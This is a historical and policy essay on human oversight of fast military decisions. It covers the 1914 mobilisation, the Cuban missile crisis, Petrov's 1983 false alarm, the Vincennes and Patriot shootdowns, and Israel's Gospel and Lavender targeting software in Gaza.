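After more argument they compromised. The army would finish deploying as planned, including on the French border, and Moltke promised that he could then send as much of it east as the Kaiser liked. The German government told London that its troops would not cross the French frontier before 7 p.m. on 3 August, according to The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923). Bethmann then objected to the plan for the 16th Division to occupy Luxembourg the next day to secure its railways. The Kaiser had an aide order the division to stay out. Moltke protested that he needed those railways, and the Kaiser told him to use others.

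Moltke went home, wept, and refused to sign the written order halting the division. One company had already taken a railway station just inside Luxembourg, and more soldiers soon drove up to tell it that there had been a mistake. At about eleven that night the Kaiser showed Moltke a telegram from King George V, who wrote that he knew of no such British offer and that Lichnowsky must have misunderstood something. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do what he liked, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

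Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, while ill and without notes, and meant it only for his wife, so the real conversation may have been less sharp. The Spectator suspected that he misremembered one point. Moltke says he proposed demanding two French fortresses as a pledge of neutrality, but Bethmann had made that proposal the day before.

General Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway section before the war, argued in a 1925 book that Moltke was wrong and the army could have turned east. Weapons and Warfare mentions the book in its account of the scene. Staab claimed that, with orders on 1 August, the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies east by the middle of the month, leaving three to hold off the French. He was defending his old department's reputation, and nobody could test his figures. But Moltke's conduct partly supports him. Moltke told the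 Kaiser that troops could go east once the deployment was complete, and he sent two corps there at the end of August. On 1 August he had no up-to-date plan for doing it sooner because he had dropped the old one sixteen months earlier.

Moltke also had a stronger objection than the difficulty of rerouting the trains. France had ordered mobilisation that afternoon, and sending the army against Russia because of one telegram would have left the French behind it. The telegram was wrong, the result of a misunderstanding in London. If the railways had been as flexible as Staab believed, the Kaiser might have spent the evening redirecting his armies in response to it.

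### The dispute over "war by timetable"

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that no great power had wanted a general war in 1914. In his account, statesmen used mobilisation as a threat, then found that their general staffs had planned it so tightly that one country's threat forced the next country to act. Barbara Tuchman had given a similar account in *The Guns of August* (1962), where heads of state try to back away "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

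Some of the best evidence for Taylor comes from Russia. On the evening of 29 July an officer was waiting at the main telegraph office in St Petersburg to send the order for general mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II, who had just received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser, cancelled the order and decided to mobilise only against Austria. His generals had no proper plan for that, and told him a partial mobilisation would wreck the general one if they needed it later. The next afternoon he gave way and agreed to general mobilisation. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

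Marc Trachtenberg, an American scholar of international politics, rejects most of Taylor's account. He argued in 1990 that the leaders knew what mobilisation meant and chose it, and he returned to the dispute in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). On 24 and 25 July the Russian government secretly decided on measures that would speed up a later mobilisation. Germany's plan depended on finishing its own mobilisation before Russia did, so the Russians could see that Germany might respond, and Trachtenberg takes their secrecy as a sign that they knew the risk. In Berlin, Moltke set out the likely sequence in a memorandum of 28 July: Austria would march into Serbia, Russia would mobilise, Austria and Germany would have to follow, and France would come in. He had foreseen this much, so the events of 1 August can hardly have surprised him.

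Trachtenberg also points out that governments bargained only because of the danger of war. Bethmann thought the Russians were bluffing until he learned of their partial mobilisation. Then, at three in the morning on 30 July, he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made his most useful offers in the same few days. So the armies cannot simply have interrupted a negotiation that was going well without them. Trachtenberg still accepts as "largely correct" the opposing claim that Russia's general mobilisation cut the diplomacy short.

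Two other contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, blame Germany, which they think wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. Copeland thinks the exact order of the mobilisations distracts from what each government preferred. The historian Holger Herwig also emphasises choices, and reports that in each country a group of perhaps five to ten people decided on war.

The leaders of 1914 took steps they knew to be dangerous, so the phrase "war by timetable" probably excuses them too much. But the timetables did determine how late they could change their minds and still make a difference. Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilisation order if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived half an hour earlier.

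### Kennedy takes a week

President John F. Kennedy read Tuchman's book in 1962, and during the Cuban crisis he told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about him. Her account of 1914 may have been unreliable, but it made him wary of being hurried.

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy's staff showed him photographs from a U-2 spy plane of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. That day he and most of his advisers expected to bomb the sites. But the Soviet government did not know what he had seen, which gave him time. For six days a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council or "ExComm", argued in secret. Kennedy kept up his public engagements, received the Soviet foreign minister without mentioning the missiles, and blamed a cold when he had to cut short a campaign trip. By the weekend he had come to prefer stopping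 ships at sea to bombing. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the air strike told Kennedy he could not promise to destroy every missile.

Kennedy said on television in December 1962 that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen so prudently. Acting that quickly would have been even riskier than he knew, because Soviet troops in Cuba also had nearly a hundred shorter-range nuclear weapons that neither he nor his advisers had heard of. The troops might have used them against the invasion that was likely to follow an air strike.

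### The quarantine

Naval officers called the operation a "limited sea blockade" until 22 October, the day Kennedy announced it, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. Kennedy called it a quarantine. A blockade is traditionally an act of war, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 Years After Blink* (1987) argues that announcing one would have been irrevocable and obliged the Soviets to respond. "Quarantine" was open to interpretation, although the ships did the same things under either name. Kennedy's proclamation also delayed the start of the quarantine until the morning of 24 October, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a day and a half to think.

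A quarantine needs a new decision for every ship, whereas an air strike needs only one, and Kennedy made many of these decisions himself. He let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, through on 25 October after it identified itself. The first ship the Navy boarded, a day later, was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, so no American sailor had to search a Soviet vessel. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went to the Navy's command post to ask Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, exactly what his captains would do if a ship refused to stop. Anderson resented the questions and, by some accounts, told McNamara that the Navy had known how to run a blockade since the eighteenth century.

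Kennedy could also ease the pressure without ending it. On 30 October, with a settlement agreed in outline, he suspended active operations while the United Nations tried to arrange inspections. The warships stayed, and the Navy Department Library records that by the next day four merchant ships were lying still at the line.

Waiting was risky because the quarantine did not stop Soviet crews from preparing the missiles already in Cuba. By 28 October American intelligence believed that all 24 launchers for medium-range missiles were ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to strike before the missiles were ready. If Khrushchev had used the time to prepare an attack, Kennedy's patience would now look like a mistake, much like Rundstedt's before Dunkirk.

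The White House's control was also limited by the quality of its news from the Atlantic. *JFK+50* (2016) recounts that on the morning of 24 October the director of the CIA told ExComm that 22 Soviet ships were heading for the quarantine line. McNamara added that two of them, the *Kimovsk* and the *Yuri Gagarin*, were close to it with a submarine between them. ExComm then heard that six ships had stopped or turned back, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, remarked that the other side had blinked. Michael Dobbs, who plotted the ships' positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), found that the *Kimovsk* had turned round the day before and was hundreds of miles away.

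The Navy's papers contradict another well-known story about the quarantine. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy wrote that the British ambassador suggested pulling the line in from 800 miles to 500, to give Khrushchev longer to think, and that the president gave the order over the Navy's protests. The political scientist Graham Allison, in *Essence of Decision* (1971), compared this account with the places where warships had met merchant ships and concluded that the admirals had not carried out the order. Researchers who later saw the operation orders found that the Navy had drawn the line at 500 miles from the beginning, to keep its ships beyond the reach of Soviet aircraft in Cuba. The ambassador may well have made his suggestion, but there seems to have been no 800-mile line to pull in. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the president gave Khrushchev more time in this way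 or that the Navy defied him.

### What Kennedy could not control on 27 October

On 27 October a Soviet missile battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. ExComm had agreed four days earlier that if this happened, American aircraft would destroy the battery responsible. The Joint Chiefs wanted to go ahead, but Kennedy held off. That evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey if this part of the bargain stayed secret. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Soviet officers on the island had fired at the U-2 without asking Moscow, so a reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for an attack he had not ordered.

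On the same day another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, which a pilot could physically have fired on his own. The next day Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet commanders might have taken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

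In the Atlantic, American destroyers had found the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. McNamara had foreseen a misunderstanding, and the Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine's crew never received it. They were out of radio contact, in stifling heat, and could not tell whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, said four decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. Other Soviet veterans doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing. The Navy Department Library cautions that most Soviet disclosures about the crisis are memoirs, which can be selective or mistaken, so exactly what Savitsky ordered remains uncertain.

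Admiral Anderson spent part of that day at a college football game in Norfolk. His box had a direct telephone line to the Atlantic Fleet. The Navy Department Library notes that he used it and other links several times to check on events, but nobody could have reached Savitsky by telephone.

### A plan as a delegation

The order the Kaiser signed on 1 August 1914 is very short. The English version in German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914), directs the army and navy to prepare for war according to the mobilisation plans and sets 2 August as the first day. The plans specified everything else, including which country to invade. A ruler who signs such an order delegates part of his judgement to the people who wrote the plan, who had only the information available at the time. Unlike a plan, a general given the same discretion can notice that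 circumstances have changed.

A ruler's control after giving an order depends on what happens if he says nothing more. Once the Kaiser had ordered mobilisation at five o'clock on 1 August, the trains would run, the 16th Division would enter Luxembourg and, four days later, German troops would attack Liège unless he intervened. He was in the position of a human on the loop. He managed to intervene for a few hours in Luxembourg, where a single division was due to cross the border at a known time and a message could reach it. Moltke could have given him more points at which to halt the operation by keeping the eastern timetable up to date, or by planning for the armies to leave their trains and wait at the frontier for a separate order to advance.

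Kennedy's quarantine did have such stopping points, during the period of grace and as each ship approached. The agreed reprisal for a lost U-2 had one too, because it still needed an order from the top, and without that order the aircraft stayed on the ground. But a stopping point helps only if the leader wants to stop. If Trachtenberg is right, few leaders in 1914 wanted that badly enough, and a more flexible timetable might have changed little. Moltke would have called the pauses themselves dangerous, since his memorandum of 28 July warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily.

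Kennedy had stopping points only in the parts of the operation that he and his advisers were watching. The Air Force had planned Maultsby's flight as a routine mission, and its fighters carried nuclear warheads under standing alert procedures. On 26 October the Air Force also test-fired a long-range Atlas missile from California over the Pacific. The launch had been scheduled before the crisis, and nobody had thought to cancel it.

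## Decisions made in minutes in missile warning and air defence, 1983 to 2003

Kennedy could take six days over the missiles in Cuba because they were still on the ground. A long-range missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a warship may have a minute or so to stop a missile fired at it. Armed forces used computers for such cases long before they had software that could list targets. A Soviet officer in 1983, the crew of an American cruiser in 1988, and the crews of American missile batteries in the Gulf in 2003 each had minutes to decide whether an attack was real.

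### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. A siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" lit up on a red screen. Petrov sat still for a few seconds, as he recalls in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025). The system then reported four more launches. According to DePastino, Petrov was supposed to alert his headquarters, which would alert the general staff, who would ask the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to decide on retaliation. The alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes the country as on alert for American revenge.

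Petrov reported a malfunction because he had reasons for doubt that no one had built into the computer. In an interview quoted in PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon*, he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the Soviet military had rushed Oko into service, and radars on the ground had picked up nothing. He was right. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

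Petrov's reasons fell well short of proof. Five missiles could have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack, and he later put the odds of a real launch at about even. Nobody can practise on real nuclear attacks, so his sense of how one would begin fails Kahneman and Klein's test for trusting intuition. He had better grounds for distrusting Oko, because he was an engineer who knew the equipment.

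Nearly all of this comes from Petrov himself. The Soviet government kept the alarm secret until the 1990s, when his former commander, Yury Votintsev, described it. Votintsev's account is evidence that the false alarm happened, but Petrov is the only source for what he was thinking, and he described it many years later. His accounts of the aftermath differ. RFE/RL reports that his superiors praised him, promised a reward that never came and then reprimanded him over paperwork, whereas in the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov* he says that he was neither rewarded nor punished.

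The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is harder to support. The same article cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that retaliation required confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in making its old procedures look safe, but the statement is plausible. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, the general staff could still have asked why it showed only five missiles and why the radars detected none. But they would have had less time to consider this, and the officer reporting the alarm would have believed it was real.

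### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

The evidence about the USS *Vincennes* is much better because the cruiser's Aegis combat system, which joins a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles, recorded its own data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the tapes for the inquiry published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), so he could compare what the radar had measured with what the crew remembered.

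On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US cruiser *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The *Vincennes* had never been in combat before that morning. Its captain, Will Rogers, had reason to expect an air attack as well. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield which airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday.

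The times below are Iranian and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis measured | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, sending transponder code 6760. | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every aircraft coming from Iran. |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet. | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable. Flight 655 is running 27 minutes late. |
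| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet. | The *Vincennes* sends its first warning, on a military frequency. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code. | The supervisor sees a military code on a separate device and announces a possible F-14. One of the ship's two main guns jams. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet. | Rogers's air-defence adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles. The commander agrees but wants a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to show that he has heard. |
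| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet. | Rogers holds his fire. |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet. | A petty officer starts to report that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire. |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing. | Rogers turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet. |

All 290 people on board died. The crew had made two separate mistakes, about what the aircraft was and about whether it was climbing.

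The crew labelled Flight 655 an F-14 because of a transponder reading. A transponder answers a radar's query with a code. Flight 655 was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Only military aircraft use Mode II. The supervisor's device picked up replies from the distance he selected, and he had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off. He left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards him. The device then probably picked up a Mode II code from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The code appeared briefly and never came back, and the main Aegis computer never attached it to the airliner, but by then the crew had entered "F-14" as the label.

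The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. To find that, an officer had to look at a small numerical display on his own console, and to tell whether an aircraft was climbing he had to compare successive readings. The mistake about altitude is stranger than the others because the petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy doctors who advised the inquiry proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the man was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously fitted the numbers to it. Another sailor was certain that he had seen 7,800 feet. The investigators found that the wreckage fell through that height about half a minute after the missiles hit the aircraft.

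A simpler explanation for part of the confusion may be that somebody on the *Vincennes* entered the airliner's old track number by hand and saw another aircraft's speed. The ship first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted 4131, which another ship was using for it. The old number soon went to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and at 10:22 one of Rogers's operators called up that track for five seconds. Crew members later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, although it never flew much above 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers in the data link between ships, but that does not rule out a mistake in manual entry.

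None of the checks on the petty officer worked. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not look at it. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had worked with and found reliable. The officer who should have provided a second check was new to the post. In the last two minutes he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while another operator asked the system more than 20 times for permission to prepare the missiles.

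The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, eighteen miles away, were following the same aircraft. At least one operator read a code that looked civilian, saw the aircraft climbing and judged it to be the regular flight that sailors called the "Haj". Two men remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain concluded that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to him, it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Rogers had taken command of the *Sides* about three minutes before he fired, but the inquiry's timeline records no message telling him what its captain thought.

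### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Aegis never labelled the aircraft as civilian. The crew entered both of its labels, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The investigation does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this. The paper uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

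The system correctly measured the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code. All three fitted an airliner, but they did not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and flew along civilian routes. The crew received no advice from the system, only correct measurements, and they believed each other instead. Teaching sailors to trust algorithms would therefore have done little for Rogers, but an arrow on the big screen showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped a lot, and Crowe recommended something similar.

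The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. The aircraft was heading straight for him from a military airfield and did not answer, so it would have stayed "assumed hostile" even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. If Crowe was right, whoever wrote the standing order about aircraft from Iran had made much of the decision before the Airbus took off. Crist had that order corrected.

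(Its silence proved little. Airliners did not normally answer on the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb to monitor the civilian one.)

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The ship's report after the engagement had repeated the crew's mistakes about height and speed. Early leaks from the inquiry blamed people rather than equipment, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* indicates. The Pentagon did promise to change the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and it disciplined nobody.

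Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds between Rogers hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. Rogers used some of that time well by waiting when he had permission to fire at 20 miles. But the gunfight took most of his attention, and some of the shortage of time came from the choice to close on the gunboats at high speed and enter Iranian waters during the fight.

### How Patriot came to fire on its own side

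Patriot is a US Army system that uses ground radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks threats, and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, recounts more than 35 years of work on the system. A contractor's engineer once told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where little else flies. Patriot has to work much lower, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley's early studies found its rules too brittle for that, coping badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first issued Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

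The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's mind about automatic operation. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results, although a failure at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia gave it some reason for concern. Ding (2024), writing on military software accidents, cites the official inquiry, which found that a small timing error had built up in a Patriot's computer over days of continuous running. The battery looked for a Scud in the wrong part of the sky and never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

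In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the second as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot crews had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire on such a missile in self-defence. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen on board. US Central Command blamed a fault in the transponder that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Register (2004) reports that British investigators also pointed to the Patriot crew's inexperience and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

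A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the mistaken target. Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft that year, and Hawley says the battery in the other case was in automatic mode, so CSET's description must fit the Tornado.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was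 ready. The interceptor was a new type that steers itself to its target in the last moments. There was no missile where the computer had sent it, and it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### What the inquiries found about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), an outside advisory body to the US defence secretary, judged the rest of Patriot's record in the invasion a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending and destroyed at least eight, and none caused any damage. The board also found three problems. The transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation,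 in which crews learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than the war they were fighting.

The board's figures show why. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few real missiles, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects the batteries engaged. An operator who had learned that the computer was almost always right would have been correct about air traffic as a whole, but would have badly overestimated the computer's accuracy on the few objects it identified as targets.

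Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army as an organisation. After 1991 it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, apparently believing that a more automatic system needed less skill. The training was largely rote drills, and the crews who fired in 2003 did what they had learned in them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the drills but also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the F/A-18 shot in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns any such system into a fully automatic one, whatever mode it is set to.

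Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about trust. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added checks before firing. Hawley still saw similar mistakes in later tests when events did not follow the script, and he doubts that better training would be enough. When a general asked him how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", Hawley answered that people are very bad at it.

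### Why a person in the loop was not enough

Petrov rightly doubted a false alarm, the *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data, and the Patriot crews deferred to wrong data. In every case, a person was in a position to say no. General advice about whether to trust machines would not have covered them all, because more suspicion might have saved the Tornado, while someone on the *Vincennes* needed to believe the display.

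Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew reasoned in much the same way, giving more weight to their prior beliefs about the enemy's behaviour than to their equipment. Petrov believed that the Americans would not attack with only five missiles, and the *Vincennes* crew believed that the Iranians would attack around 4 July. Petrov was right, but the *Vincennes* crew acted on a mistaken belief and killed 290 people. Petrov's case does not establish a general rule that human instinct corrects machines, especially since he is famous because he was right.

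A second, independent source of information would probably have helped more than a change of attitude. Petrov had one in the ground radars. The captain of the *Sides*, with an older ship and fewer distractions, had come to the right conclusion, but it did not reach Rogers. The Patriot crews had almost nothing to check their own computer against. Links between units are expensive and dull compared with a rule that a human must approve, but they would have given the human information on which to base the decision. Using them takes time, though, which is sometimes not available.

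### The case for automatic fire

A radar 20 metres above the sea can see a missile skimming the waves at five metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a ship has a little over 90 seconds to detect it, classify it and shoot it down. The ship has about 30 seconds if the missile flies three times as fast, and several may arrive together. A person who insists on approving each shot in such an attack may lose the ship. The *Stark* had a Phalanx, an automatic gun designed to shoot down such missiles, but the gun was on standby when the missiles hit.

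Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that large salvoes of ballistic missiles clearly require near-autonomous defence, and that operators who supervise the system too closely can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much. The Air Force's reaction to the shooting down of the F/A-18 shows the danger of too much control. It took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the order was never tested in an attack.

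People still exercise judgement in automatic defence, but they do it earlier, when they choose the settings. CSET describes an Aegis mode called Auto-Special, in which the system fires on anything that meets set conditions unless somebody stops it. The conditions can include speed, height, direction and distance. On the day of the shooting, the *Vincennes* had a rule that would have labelled some very high aircraft as enemies if they flew faster than 1,150 knots, far above the speed of an ordinary airliner. Its working Phalanx was in automatic mode under a "hold fire" order, so the crew had already decided that the gun should follow targets but wait to fire.

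Whoever chooses the settings must also decide how sure to be before firing. The threshold for an attack given earlier, *C*/(*B* + *C*), applies roughly to the *Vincennes*. Suppose that a hit on the cruiser would have killed 37 people, as on the *Stark*, that shooting down an airliner kills 290, and that every life counts the same. Then firing makes sense only if the chance of a real attack is above 290/327, or about 89 per cent. The Navy's orders to captains in the Gulf pointed to a lower figure, since they included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A navy may reasonably put its own crew first, but it should make that choice deliberately, and it can do so months ahead with legal advice.

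The argument for automatic fire is therefore strongest where almost nothing harmless looks like the target, as with a sea-skimming missile on the open ocean, and where a mistaken shot would do little harm. It is weaker near a busy airport. It hardly applies to nuclear retaliation, because a mistake could kill millions and a country whose submarines can survive an attack does not need to respond within minutes.

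*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and calls for independent certification before the military buys it. Certification would have caught the missing altitude on the *Vincennes*'s large screens. It would probably not have caught the arrangement that killed Nathan White, because commanders improvised it during a war to give people more control. A battalion that changes its settings in the field needs to test the new combination there and make sure everyone who can give an order knows which mode the launchers are in.

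## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

From October 2023, Israeli officers used software to pick targets in Gaza that were mostly buildings. Buildings do not move, so much of the time pressure came from the army's own plans. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had only minutes to decide because their computers showed an incoming missile. On 7 October, militants led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel began bombing the same day and had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

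### How Gospel and Lavender find targets

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank", a list of the exact locations of tunnels, rocket launchers and people that it could attack if war came. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry and had to keep the information current, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each entry. Aviv Kohavi, who had recently retired as head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software found 100 a day.

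He was talking about Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a decision-support system that recommends buildings and other fixed sites as targets. It combines the results of hundreds of smaller programs that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in half an hour. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on press reports, says Gospel's targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Better prediction would not keep such a building off the list, because somebody decided that it should count as a target.

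Lavender nominates people as targets by giving almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Its engineers gave it data on people whom Israel already believed to be members. The program finds features those people share, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses, and looks for them in everyone else. Officers choose the score above which a person may become a target. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data include known members and many people whose status is unknown, but no confirmed civilians.

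Some of those features would have meant something different once the war began. On 13 October Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours, and families who fled lost, swapped and shared their phones. Unless the engineers corrected for this, the system would have kept treating a change of phone as a sign of a militant, even though it now suggested a displaced person.

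### From a name to a strike

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is the fullest account of how officers used the list. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published it that April, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. The officers are anonymous, and describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Each officer saw only part of the operation.

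They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, including junior men whom Israel had never tracked and so could not name. About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's nominations and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's results without looking at the evidence for each name. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.

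An officer would first check that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice, because the army assumed the armed groups had no women. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when he came home. Officers then chose a bomb, usually an unguided one for junior militants because guided bombs were expensive and scarce. Last, they compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a limit. In the first weeks, the limit for a junior militant was 15 according to one officer and 20 according to another. For a few senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100.

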